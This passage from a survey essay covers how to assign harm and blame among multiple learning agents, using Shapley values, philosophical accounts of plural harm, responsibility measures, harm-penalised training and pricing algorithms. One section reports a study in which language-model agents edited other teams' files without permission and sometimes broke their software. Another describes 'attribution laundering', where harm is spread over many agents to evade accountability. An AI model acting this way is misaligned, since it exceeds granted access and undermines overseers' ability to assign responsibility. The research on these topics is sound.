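The number of participants doesn't show which kind of case it is. Even if hundreds of AI agents joined a single break-in, each of them might have been necessary.

### Dividing the loss

The usual way to divide a joint loss is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the loss C avoids if the agents in group $S$ stop. We imagine the $n$ agents stopping one after another, record how much each one adds when its turn comes, and average over every possible order:

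$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all agents, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ stop before agent $i$. The tank example has only two orders. With wide valves, the first agent to stop saves nothing and the second saves 600. With narrow valves, the first saves 600 and the second saves nothing. Each agent stops first in one order and second in the other, so each is assigned the average, 300, in both tanks.

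This is useful for working out a bill, because C's grower receives 600 and two agents that did the same thing pay the same amount. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) restates a theorem that only the Shapley value has all three of these properties: the shares add up to the whole loss, agents with equal contributions get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on what it adds to each group and never falls when those amounts rise.

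Assigning each agent 300 loses information needed to decide what to do about the tank. A regulator with power over only one of the agents can save C 600 if the valves are narrow and nothing if they are wide, so 300 is the wrong forecast in both cases. Each agent would also be assigned 300 if it took 3 a round from C independently of the other.

The Shapley value can also assign agents a share of a loss for things they never did. In the original example, A drained the tank, and B would have learned to drain it from round 21 if A had not. Stopping A saves 120, stopping the idle B saves nothing, and stopping both saves 600. A's share is the average of 120 and 600, which is 360. B's share is the average of 0 and 480, so it owes 240 even though it took no water. If B is held to its actual conduct, A's share becomes 600 and B's becomes zero. Anyone who uses the Shapley value for compensation should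 either hold responses fixed or leave out agents that did nothing.

### Acts that harm together

Derek Parfit suggested in 1984 that acts can harm somebody together even if none of them does so alone. As Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, formulate the idea, a group of events harms someone if and only if

1. they would have been better off had none of the events occurred, and
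2. the same is not true of any smaller group within it.

The second condition excludes irrelevant events. Without it, A's draining, B's draining and a blackbird's song would count as together harming C. A single event counts as a group of one, so the principle gives the same results as the counterfactual account for single acts and also applies to groups. With wide valves, A and B together harmed C, although neither did so alone.

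*Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* objects that the pair makes no difference either. Its example is a journal that rejects a submission if either of two reviewers recommends it. Both do, and each would have done so whatever the other thought. If they had not both recommended rejection, one of them still would have. Similarly, in the nearest world where A and B don't both drain the tank, one of them does, and C still gets 4. Parfit's principle compares the outcome with a more distant world in which neither drains it. But the main appeal of the counterfactual account was its requirement that harming someone make a difference to them for the worse, and a defender who adopts the principle gives that up. The paper favors keeping that requirement, accepting that neither the acts nor the pair harmed anyone, and finding other grounds for holding people responsible.

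That position is consistent, but it matters little to a regulator who can shut both valves. C gains 600 if both are shut, however distant that world is from the actual one.

Narrow valves cause Parfit's principle more trouble. Each agent's draining is already a harm by itself, so the pair is not the smallest group, and the principle implies that A and B did not harm C together. Carlson and colleagues give a similar case in which two people independently inject a victim with substances that are harmless separately and lethal when mixed. This looks like a better example of harming together than two simultaneous gunshots, since neither injection would have done anything without the other. Yet the principle implies that each person harmed the victim individually and that they did not do so together.

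Neil Feit's account of plural harm gives the expected answer here because it adds that a group made up of harmful groups is itself harmful. Feit discusses a different case, in which three people shoot a victim and any two of the shots would have been fatal. Parfit's principle implies that each pair of shootings harmed the victim but that all three together did not.

The addition creates a problem if we define benefit as the mirror image of harm. Suppose a man's headache leaves his welfare at 2. One painkiller would raise it to 10, but he takes two, which give him heartburn and leave him at 8. If he had skipped one pill, he would still have taken the other. Each pill therefore makes him worse off by 2, so on Feit's account the two together harm him. But he would have been worse off if he had taken neither, whereas skipping just one would have left him better off, so the two pills also benefit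 him together. Feit's account concerns harm overall, and nothing can be both harmful and beneficial to the same person overall, so Carlson and colleagues consider the problem fatal.

Feit could deny that benefit mirrors harm. Feit's critics reply that the contradiction would remain even without the word "benefit", because a group of acts could then be both harmful and the exact opposite of harmful, which no single act can be. Feit prefers a version in which harmful groups combine only if they are equally harmful. The two pills are equally harmful, so this restriction doesn't remove the contradiction. It also seems arbitrary.

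Jedenheim Edling revises the account for cases in which one harmful act depends on another. Suppose the valves are wide and B drains the tank only because it copies A. If A had held off, B would have too, so A's act harms C by itself and Feit's account leaves B out. Under the revised account, the verdict depends on what would have happened if one of the acts had occurred without the other. Either alone would have emptied the tank, so the pair harmed C. This test is in effect a fixed-response comparison, and it seems well suited to learners that imitate each other. But the revised account also counts groups of harmful groups as harmful, so it gives the same contradictory result about the painkillers.

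Another objection is that all of these accounts can place an agent in a harmful group when its own act did no damage. Suppose X shoots Z dead, and Y then fires at the body. If X had not fired, Y's shot would have killed Z. The accounts therefore say that the two shootings together harm Z, although Z was already dead when Y fired. Likewise, B would be in a harmful group with A if it opened a wide valve just after A had emptied the tank. Belonging to such a group is thus weak evidence that an agent did any damage, and a court would need some further reason to make B pay.

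Carlson and colleagues suspect that all these failures have one source. If harming someone means adversely affecting their well-being, they doubt that counterfactuals alone can capture what "affecting" means. Thieme's argument about grounding supports a similar diagnosis. If this diagnosis is right, extending the test from single acts to pairs can't repair the account, because the extended test still relies on counterfactuals.

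### Degrees of responsibility

Computer scientists have mostly set aside the question of which groups cause harm and tried to give each agent a number. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed an influential one in 2004. An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things one would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. With narrow valves, C's loss already depends on each agent, so $k$ is 0 and both have a degree of 1. With wide valves, someone would have to shut B's valve before A's made any difference, so $k$ is 1 and both have a degree of ½. Unlike the Shapley value, this separates the two tanks. But the degrees are not shares of anything, since they add up to 2 in one tank and 1 in the other.

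The degree of responsibility also falls as redundant agents join in. If ten agents each open a wide valve, each has a degree of one tenth, though C is no better off. An agent acting alone may even be able to dilute its own responsibility. C's crop dies if the tank is empty in more than 83 of the 100 rounds. Suppose only A drains the tank. If A drains it in exactly 84 rounds, the crop's death depends on every one of those rounds, so each round has a degree of 1. If A drains it in all 100, 16 other rounds would have to change before any particular round mattered, so each round's degree drops to 1/17.

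In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) extend the measure to agents that act repeatedly. They design their versions so that an agent can't lower its own degree of responsibility by increasing the number of its actions that would have to change. Their versions also take into account how many separate causes of the outcome an agent had a part in.

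Triantafyllou and colleagues find a further problem when one agent's action depends on another's. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin sees this and poisons the coffee in response, and the victim survives. The Halpern-Pearl test permits us to hold the poisoning fixed, in which case the antidote counts as saving the victim's life. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee. They looked for faults of this kind in a card game called Goofspiel. In games with 12 actions, at least two actions usually violated a condition meant to exclude such faults. When they corrected for this fault and a related one, the largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method. Learning agents respond to each other constantly, so an auditor who skips this correction may get badly distorted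 scores.

### What a blame score can satisfy

In their 2021 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare several ways of assigning blame, which here means a score for how much an agent contributed to a shortfall, with no suggestion of fault. They consider a team with one shared objective and take the shortfall to be the best return the team could have had minus the return it got. A and B don't share C's objective, but we can put C's total in place of the team's return, which makes the shortfall 600. Besides the Shapley value, the methods include:

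- *Marginal contribution*, which blames each agent for whatever it could have saved alone.
- *Max-efficient rationality*, which assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than that group could have saved.
- *Average participation*, their own proposal, which divides what each group could have saved equally among the members that make a difference to at least one group, and then averages over the groups.

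| Method | Each agent, wide valves | Total, wide valves | Each agent, narrow valves | Total, narrow valves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0 | 0 | Needs a tie-breaking rule | 600 |
| Shapley value | 300 | 600 | 300 | 600 |
| Average participation | 100 | 200 | 300 | 600 |

Average participation preserves some of the difference between the tanks and never assigns more blame than the total loss, but it leaves 400 of the loss unassigned when the valves are wide.

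Some compromise is unavoidable. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- **Efficiency.** The blame adds up to the whole shortfall.
- **Symmetry.** Agents that contribute equally get equal blame.
- **Invariance.** An agent that makes no difference to any group gets no blame.
- **Performance monotonicity.** With the other agents' policies fixed, an agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that does at least as well.

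The Shapley value fails the last one. Suppose B drains the tank in every round, and A can either do nothing or put some water aside for C beforehand. C's reward per round is:

| | B drains | B holds off |
|---|---|---|
| A does nothing | 4 | 10 |
| A puts water aside | 5 | 7 |

If A does nothing, it could have added 1 to C's water by improving before B did, and nothing by improving afterwards, so its blame is the average, 0.5. If A puts water aside, improving first would add nothing, because A is already doing the best it can while B drains. But if B improved first, C would get 7, and A could then add 3 by leaving the water alone, so A's blame is 1.5. Putting water aside therefore triples A's blame, even though it gives C more water than doing nothing.

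The same thing happened in a simulation in which one agent could override another's moves. The overriding agent did best when it had an accurate model of its partner. Marginal contribution and average participation also assigned it the least blame in that case, but the Shapley value did not. This difference would matter to an engineer who used blame as a training signal.

In another simulation, similar to the case of the two tanks, four agents could improve the result only if at least $m$ of them changed what they did. When $m$ was 1, marginal contribution assigned more total blame than the shortfall. When $m$ was 2, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame. The Shapley value assigned the same total blame for every $m$.

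All of these methods require the agents' policies, which an evaluator usually has to estimate. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add a requirement that no agent get more blame merely because the evaluator is unsure what its policy was. They name it after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Assigning blame from the best available estimate of the policies typically broke this requirement. Giving each agent separately the lowest blame it could get under any policies consistent with the evidence satisfied it, but left more of the shortfall unassigned as the uncertainty grew. The unassigned part may be large when agents' policies change as they learn.

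### When nobody is responsible, or everybody is

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use a stricter, yes-or-no definition of responsibility. An agent is responsible for an outcome only if it could have prevented it whatever the others did. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If neither does, neither is responsible for the execution, because neither could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival alone. This is a responsibility gap, which also occurs in the tank with wide valves. In another example, the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. Each factory could have saved the fish, so both are responsible and each can blame the other. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility, which also occurs in the tank with narrow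 valves.

Making agents act in turn sometimes closes a responsibility gap. Suppose a woman and two men enter a dance competition, each has a costume in three colours, and the team needs a man and a woman in the same colour. If they choose independently, none of them can guarantee a match. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified. Turn-taking doesn't close the gap when the valves are wide, because the first agent can't guarantee a full tank, and if it drains the tank, the second can't either. It also can't remove diffusion of responsibility that exists when everyone acts at once.

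With two agents, a table is enough to check for gaps and diffusion. For a large population described by a logical formula, Jiang and Naumov prove that both checks are computationally hard, even if every agent acts only once and in a fixed order. Unless P = NP, no efficient method works in every case. Checking for gaps is harder than checking for diffusion, because it is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

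When no individual is responsible for a loss, a group may still be. In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) begin by defining a group as responsible for an outcome if the outcome occurred, the group had a strategy that its members knew would prevent it, and no smaller group within it had such a strategy. The last condition closely resembles Parfit's. Under this definition, A and B are responsible as a group if the valves are wide, and each is responsible alone if the valves are narrow.

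The new definitions drop the requirement that the bad outcome occur. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment, and a medical AI can recommend treatments that lower this to 55%, 30% or 10%. None of them is certain to save the patient, so under the original definition the AI is never responsible. Under one of the new definitions, it is responsible if it recommends anything but the 10% option, because it didn't make the risk as low as possible. Under another, it is not responsible whichever treatment it recommends, because none raises the risk above 60%. This applies the distinction between harming and failing to benefit to risks, and the distinction still depends on the chosen starting point.

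Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, combine probabilities with the Shapley value. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6. Even with both braking, there was a 0.12 chance of a crash, so only 0.88 is left to divide. The chance of a crash is 0.6 if only the second car brakes and 0.2 if only the first does. The first car's responsibility is therefore

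$$\tfrac12(0.6 - 0.12) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.2) = 0.64$$

and the second car's is 0.24. The car with the better brakes bears more responsibility because it had more power to prevent the crash.

This seems reasonable if the brakes are taken as given. But if the second car's brakes had never worked in the snow, the same calculation would give it a responsibility of zero and the first car 0.8. An operator could then escape responsibility by neglecting maintenance. To prevent this, the model has to include the earlier decision not to fix the brakes. Likewise, it has to include a developer's decision to release an agent that can't learn to leave water for others.

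### Telling the cases apart

An evaluator who can rerun the tank needs only four runs to detect overdetermination: one with both agents, one without A, one without B and one without either. *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System* (Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025) defines an outcome as overdetermined if it occurs in the actual run and when either act alone is missing, but not when both are. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes pre-emption, and the paper divides overdetermination into six types. In early pre-emption, one chain of events cuts off the other before the outcome. In late pre-emption, the outcome itself cuts off the other chain. In the remaining four types, both chains run to completion, and the types differ in whether the chains work through the same condition and whether they finish at the same time.

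The type of case matters because most people would hold only the first agent responsible in a case of pre-emption, but both agents if both chains contributed. Yet small modelling choices can change a case's type. Sarmiento and colleagues discuss a boat that stops because a bridge has collapsed across the river, while a second bridge has collapsed further on. The first collapse pre-empts the second if the boat is modelled as stopping because of an obstacle directly ahead, but both collapses are causes if it is modelled as stopping because the river is blocked. The same can happen if B opens its valve a minute after A. B may look like a joint cause if the model includes only whether the tank ends up empty, but a model that includes the water level each minute may show that the tank was already empty when B opened its valve.

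Overdetermination is also easy to confuse with ordinary joint causation. Bernstein, in *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell us About Overdetermination*, describes two children whose rocks hit a window at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the window, but the glass would have shattered with slightly less force, so one could say that the two rocks jointly caused the actual breakage. Two wide valves probably also drain the tank faster than one. But C draws last and gets 4 either way, so the speed doesn't affect C's loss, and an evaluator should describe the outcome in no more detail than C's interests require.

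With hundreds of agents, nobody can test every combination. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a simpler measure as part of a design for recording and investigating what AI agents do. They worry about what they call attribution laundering, in which a system spreads a harmful act over so many interchangeable agents that stopping any one of them would have changed nothing. Their measure, the synergy residual, compares the loss avoided by stopping everyone with the sum of the losses avoided by stopping each agent separately:

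$$\rho = \frac{v(N) - \sum_{i \in N} v(\{i\})}{v(N)}$$

In HANSARD, $v$ is roughly the probability that stopping a group would have averted the harm, with everyone else free to react. If we use C's losses instead, $\rho$ is $(600 - 0)/600 = 1$ with wide valves and $(600 - 1{,}200)/600 = -1$ with narrow ones. $\rho$ can be at most 1 but has no lower limit. For example, if ten agents were all needed to drain the tank, it would be $-9$.

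HANSARD reports $\rho$ alongside the Shapley value. Together they give much of the information that the figure of 300 leaves out. HANSARD also uses the modified Halpern-Pearl test to look for individual causes. With wide valves, the test would identify neither A nor B as a cause, and an operator might present this result as clearing them both. But a $\rho$ of 1 shows that the agents together caused the loss, even though no single agent was decisive.

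A value near zero is harder to interpret because different situations can produce it. Suppose the valves are wide for 50 rounds and narrow for the other 50. Stopping either agent alone saves 300 and stopping both saves 600, so $\rho$ is 0, as it would be if each agent independently took 3 a round. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the measure behaves in such mixed cases or calibrated it against incidents with known causes.

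The result also depends on how the investigator defines the harm. In the original example, $\rho$ is $(600 - 120)/600 = 0.8$ if the harm is C's lost reward. If the harm is the death of the crop, $\rho$ is 0, because stopping A alone would have prevented it. C would have got 520 and needed only 500.

A high value is not evidence of bad intent, since engineers often add redundant agents so that a system keeps working when one fails. HANSARD includes a live warning for structures in which no single agent is decisive, and Sardianos and colleagues expect that a badly chosen threshold would trigger either too many alarms for operators to handle or none at all. The full measure also requires replaying an incident with agents removed, which may be impossible if a company runs its agents on somebody else's model, because the owner can change the model without notice.

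## Training agents to avoid harming each other

A measure of harm can be used to audit agents after the damage is done, but an engineer can also add it to the reward an agent trains on. The agent then changes its behaviour to score better, and other agents may adapt to that change. As a result, a measure that gives sensible results on a recorded run can still have bad effects in training. In most experiments with such rewards, however, only one agent learns.

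### Considerate agents in a shared kitchen

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add a bonus to an agent's own reward $r_1$ when it finishes its task. The bonus depends on $F(s')$, the return that others can expect from the state it leaves behind. In its last step, the agent therefore receives

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 F(s')$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the two "caring coefficients", $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, set the weight on itself and on others. As noted earlier, the others have fixed policies and act only afterwards.

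In one set of tests, two agents use a kitchen one after the other, and every action carries a penalty of 1. Without the bonus, the first agent left the fridge open, which ruined the remaining ingredients and made the second agent's task impossible. With both coefficients at 1, the first agent took one extra step to close the fridge.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried an idea from Krakovna and colleagues, a bonus based on how well the first agent could do the second agent's task itself. This worked just as well for the fridge, but it failed when the second agent had a peanut allergy and needed the kitchen disinfected. The first agent had no allergy, so it only cleaned the kitchen, which takes one step instead of two. It disinfected the kitchen only when its bonus reflected the second agent's own needs.

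Too large a bonus can lower the agents' average reward. In another test, two agents make boxes in a factory with a single key. With $\alpha_2$ at 0, the first agent leaves without returning the key, so the second can't make a box. With a slightly higher $\alpha_2$, the first agent returns the key and loses almost no reward. With a much higher $\alpha_2$, it also hauls materials to the factory for the second agent, and loses more reward this way than the second gains.

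This happens because the standard $F$ also rewards helping, while the loss-only version counts only losses. In a test where six agents wanted to play with the same doll, the standard bonus led the first agent to leave the doll near most of the others. With the loss-only bonus, it left the doll where it had found it, because moving it would have made things worse for one of the others.

### Robots that cause trouble only together

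Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, study robots that do no damage individually but do some jointly, such as warehouse robots that block a corridor when several carry large shelves through it. A central monitor calculates a joint penalty $R_N(s)$ for the state $s$ and splits it among the robots. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, robot $i$ gets the share $B_i$:

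$$b_i = \tfrac12\Bigl(R^* + R_N(s) - \min_{s'} R_N(s')\Bigr), \qquad B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R_N(s)$$

$R^*$ is the largest possible joint penalty. The states $s'$ are those robot $i$ could have brought about by changing only what it controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries, with the other robots' behaviour held fixed.

In the tank example, suppose the joint penalty is C's loss of 6 a round, and A and B both open their valves. Each agent's share of the penalty is 3 a round whether the valves are wide or narrow, which matches the Shapley value. Now suppose the valves are narrow and a third agent keeps its valve shut. Then $b_i$ is 6 for A and B and 3 for the third agent, because the $R^*$ term never disappears. The third agent therefore gets a penalty of 1.2 a round for doing nothing.

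Despite this flaw, the blame method did well in a test with two delivery robots in a room where they couldn't avoid all side effects. When the robots trained only on their deliveries, side effects occurred in 40.33% of the states they passed through. The rate was 46.83% with a version of the considerate reward adapted to robots that act at the same time, and 10.33% with the blame method. Rustagi and Saisubramanian suggest that the considerate robots were less cautious because joint penalties are smaller with so few robots. The standard deviations were five to seven points, so the rise from 40% to 47% could be due to chance, but the fall to 10% probably isn't.

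The robots also put their own tasks first, and reduce side effects only as far as they can without performing worse on those tasks. A gets 12 a round for draining the tank and 3 for leaving it alone. If A had the same priorities and its task were to collect that reward, it would drain the tank every round, however much C lost, unless the engineer allowed it to fall somewhat short of its best result.

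### Harm limits for a single learner

An engineer can also set a limit on harm that the agent has to respect while it pursues its task. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, do this for simulated vehicles, using a modified version of the counterfactual harm formula from Richens and colleagues. Their default is a safe policy, which is to brake as hard as possible. Let $G_\pi$ be the worst safety violation that follows from a given state under the learned policy, and $G_\mu$ the worst under braking, with the same random disturbances in both. Positive values are unsafe. The harm is

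$$\max\{0,\ G_\pi - \max(0, G_\mu)\}$$

and training pushes its average towards zero. If a crash is already unavoidable, the agent gets a penalty only for making it worse than braking would have. Standard methods penalise the whole crash, and since no policy can avoid it, the penalty weight keeps rising until learning becomes unstable.

A harm-limited policy can limit either the probability of harm or its size. Limiting the probability worked best for a small rover on a track with uncertain friction, which caused harm in 2% of runs, compared with 3% to 10% for methods without a harm limit. Limiting the size worked best for a tractor-trailer learning to park, which caused harm in 11% of runs, compared with 14% to 23% for methods without a limit. In each case, the other kind of limit did no better than some of the methods without one.

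Vaskov and colleagues leave settings with several agents to future work. Braking is a good default on an empty track, but in traffic it can cause the car behind to crash. How often this happens depends on what the other drivers have learned.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalise how often harm occurs. For a patient in condition $x$, treatment $a$ scores

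$$Y(a) - \beta\,\mathrm{HR}(x; a, a')$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $\beta$ is the weight on harm, and the harm rate $\mathrm{HR}$ is the probability that the patient does worse on $a$ than on a reference treatment $a'$. In their example, four patients each get surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Using surgery only the first time gives 29 and halves the harm rate to a quarter.

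Another test of the method used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. A policy trained only on outcomes had an outcome score of 6.063 and a harm rate of 0.268. The penalty cut the harm rate by 51% to 76% and the outcome score by 6% to 19%, depending on the settings.

One of those settings is the correlation between the outcomes a patient would have on the two treatments, which cannot be learned from any data. Suppose a treatment is better than the reference by 1 on average, and outcomes on both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The harm rate is 24% if the correlation is 0, 16% if it is 0.5, and zero if it is 1. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. They also assume that patients don't affect each other and that the environment responds the same way at all times. Both assumptions are reasonable for HIV treatment but false for learners sharing a tank.

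### Favours between language-model agents

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, gave pairs of language-model agents separate programming tasks in a shared repository. Each agent could edit only its own files and had to ask a reviewer for any other changes. When the reviewer became unavailable, agents often made the changes for each other, although nobody had told them to and they shared no reward. Some of these changes broke software belonging to an absent team. Choudhury and colleagues count such a change as harmful if undoing it makes the absent team's failing tests pass again.

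They designed "trap" tasks in which the obvious change breaks the absent team's software but a safe alternative exists. They then tried penalising harmful favours, and separately tried giving the agents feedback. Raw feedback listed the recently edited files whenever something had broken, while causal feedback identified the code responsible. The agents kept a record of earlier tasks, so they could adapt without retraining. Each condition had 200 trap tasks, and the published percentages give these counts:

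| | Harmful favours | Harmless favours | No favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68 | 87 | 45 |
| Harm penalty | 34 | 107 | 59 |
| Raw feedback | 42 | 123 | 35 |
| Causal feedback | 36 | 138 | 26 |

The penalty cut the share of favours that were harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also made agents less cooperative. They did favours in 70.5% of tasks, down from 77.5%, and the success rate of the agents that needed help also fell by 7 percentage points. Harmless favours still became more common. Causal feedback prevented almost as many harmful favours as the penalty did, and it raised the share of tasks in which agents did favours to 87%. This is probably because agents can learn from a penalty only that a favour was harmful, but can learn from causal feedback what to change.

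A stricter rule reduced cooperation much more. When Choudhury and colleagues told agents to edit only what their own tasks required, the agents stopped harming each other but also stopped doing each other favours. Those that needed help could almost never finish their tasks without it.

All these interventions used a single GPT model. The main experiment had no penalty or feedback and tested four models. For three of them, between 25% and 75% of favours on trap tasks were harmful, compared with at most 1.4% for Claude, which often found the safe alternative by itself. The choice of model may matter more than the penalty.

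### Charging for harm and paying to avoid it

A penalty can make agents safer only if they can respond to it. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) simulates a market in which each interaction has a probability $p$ of being beneficial. The interaction's expected harm to others is $(1-p)h$, where $h$ is the size of the harm if it turns out badly. Each of the two agents involved pays a share $\rho$ of this expected harm.

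Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 1 lowered total welfare from 262.14 to −67.51, while the average probability that an accepted interaction was harmful stayed at 0.315. The agents followed scripts and could not change their behaviour in response to the charge, so the same interactions took place and only the charge for them increased. Welfare fell by about 33 for every 0.1 added to $\rho$, as one would expect when the amount of harm being charged for is fixed.

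The final figure also overstates the loss, because at $\rho = 1$ each agent is charged for the whole harm. When $\rho$ is 0.5, the two charges together equal the harm, and welfare is 97.32. In a companion simulation with $\rho = 1$, Aiersilan and Savitt let the threshold for accepting interactions adapt. The probability of harm fell by 34% and welfare rose by 137%. The main result is therefore weak evidence against charging learning agents for harm.

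*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) is more favourable to penalties based on how responsible each agent is. It derives the smallest penalty that keeps harm within a chosen bound, and its experiments show a better trade-off between harm and welfare in all the settings tested. It argues that agents will move away from a harmful pattern of behaviour once the penalty makes it less rewarding than the alternatives. This works only if the agents can find those alternatives.

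Another possibility is to pay the agent for causing less harm. In Helou (2026), *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, an agent travels towards a goal and can go fast and pollute heavily, go slowly and pollute moderately, or take a detour that reduces existing pollution. Only a second party, the principal, suffers from the pollution. Without a subsidy, the agent learned to go fast. When the principal paid it a flat subsidy for taking the detour, the agent chose the detour more often, pollution fell and total welfare rose. Helou shows the size of these effects only in graphs.

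Welfare here is the sum of both parties' rewards, so the subsidy cancels out. In the market simulation, by contrast, nobody receives the charge, so it lowers welfare.

Helou also describes how the principal could learn the smallest payment that makes an agent choose a given action. It would take 9 a round to make A leave the tank alone. But with the earlier welfare figures, total welfare is 18 a round when A drains the tank and 15 when it doesn't, so a principal maximising the total would pay nothing and C would still get 4. A principal who did pay A would also be treating its draining as normal and C's water as a benefit to be bought, which C's grower might well dispute.

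### Which account of harm each method assumes

None of these methods includes a full theory of harm, but the baseline each one uses determines which philosophical account it resembles, if any.

| Method | Baseline | Closest account | How other agents behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate reward, standard version | None | None, since it also rewards benefits | Fixed policies, after the learner has finished |
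| Considerate reward, losses only | The state at the start | Historical | The same |
| Blame for joint side effects | The best the robot could have done | Counterfactual, with the best alternative | Held fixed when assigning blame |
| Harm limit for vehicles | Braking | Counterfactual, with a fixed default | No other agents |
| Harm rate for patients | A reference treatment | Counterfactual, counting cases | Patients don't affect each other |
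| Penalty for harmful favours | The repository without the favour | Counterfactual | The absent team never acts |
| Charge for expected harm | None; each interaction is harmful or beneficial | Non-comparative | Scripted in the main test |
| Subsidy for the detour | What the agent does without payment | None, since it aims at total welfare | A single learner |

The two considerate rewards are harder to classify than the table suggests, because the historical and counterfactual accounts agree in the kitchen. Nothing there changes unless the first agent changes it, so the starting state is also what the second agent would have found if the first had done nothing. The two accounts would differ if a third agent were moving things around at the same time.

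### When other agents adapt to the trained one

None of these methods uses a baseline that accounts for a third party learning in response, so the baseline can go out of date during training. Rustagi and Saisubramanian report this problem in their own method, which calculates each robot's penalty from the policies the robots had before retraining. Once several robots have changed their policies, they may end up together in situations for which no penalty exists, and side effects may persist. Recalculating the penalties after every change would take too much computation, so the researchers train a model to predict penalties in new situations. This helped in simulations with 25 or more robots, but the predictions are still based on what happened under the old policies.

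The same thing can happen at the tank even if A responds to its penalty as intended. Suppose an engineer assumes B will stay idle, puts C's loss from A's draining at 600, and gives harm a weight of 2. Draining now gains A 900 but carries a penalty of 1,200, so A stops. B then learns to drain from round 21. C ends up with 520, an improvement of 120 instead of the 600 the engineer expected, and A has given up 900.

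If the engineer had used the smaller figure from the start, A would have kept draining. The engineer could instead give B the same kind of penalty once B starts to drain. With A now idle, B's 80 rounds of draining reduce C's total by 480, and a large enough weight on the penalty makes B stop too. C then gets 1,000. A fixed-response comparison can therefore be a good training signal even when it poorly predicts what one agent's restraint will achieve, provided that every agent able to take over has the same penalty. An engineer who controls only A can't penalize B.

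Payments can go out of date too. Helou proves that the principal can bring average welfare close to its maximum over a long enough period, but the proof covers one agent in an environment whose rules stay the same. If other learners changed what A could earn by draining, the principal would have to recalculate the payment.

### Costs that fall on someone else

A trained agent may also reduce the harm it is penalized for by making somebody else worse off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give an example with three agents that walk to the same exit one after the other. The second agent has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 whenever somebody crosses it. If the first agent gives the second a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it also loses 50 building a fence to keep the third agent out, because sparing the second agent a loss of 20 is now worth 200 to it.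 The third agent then has to take a longer route, although the first agent gives it as much weight as itself.

A loss is easier to miss when the measure excludes whoever bears it. In the market simulation, welfare looks highest, at 262.14, when agents pay nothing for harm, because that figure leaves out outsiders' losses. Similarly, Yang and colleagues trained assistants to help one user, and a bystander's losses did not affect the assistants' reward.

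Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase both the user's and the bystander's empowerment, or control over events. This helped the bystander in 52% of 106 layouts, but it lowered the user's reward. Including the bystander therefore made the assistant consider part of the bystander's loss and shifted some of that loss back to the user. Neither person learned to respond to the assistant in these tests. A real bystander might learn to stay away, and an assistant trained with a fixed model of the bystander could not account for that.

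## Testing the criteria on pricing algorithms

Many sellers use software to set their prices, and some of it learns from its own sales. This software usually learns to raise the seller's profit, so customers' losses don't count, just as the bystander's didn't in Yang and colleagues' tests. If rival sellers' algorithms learn to keep prices high, customers pay more even if no seller intended it. This is the best-studied real case of learners changing other people's outcomes, and economists have a standard comparison for it.

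### The competitive price and the monopoly price

At the competitive price, which economists call the Bertrand-Nash price, no seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price while the others kept theirs. At the monopoly price, the sellers' combined profit is as high as possible. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calculated both for a simulated market in which four sellers each pay 1 to supply a unit:

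| | Competitive | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| Profit per seller | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Customers who buy nothing | 2% | 24% |

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, use an index that places a market between the two:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

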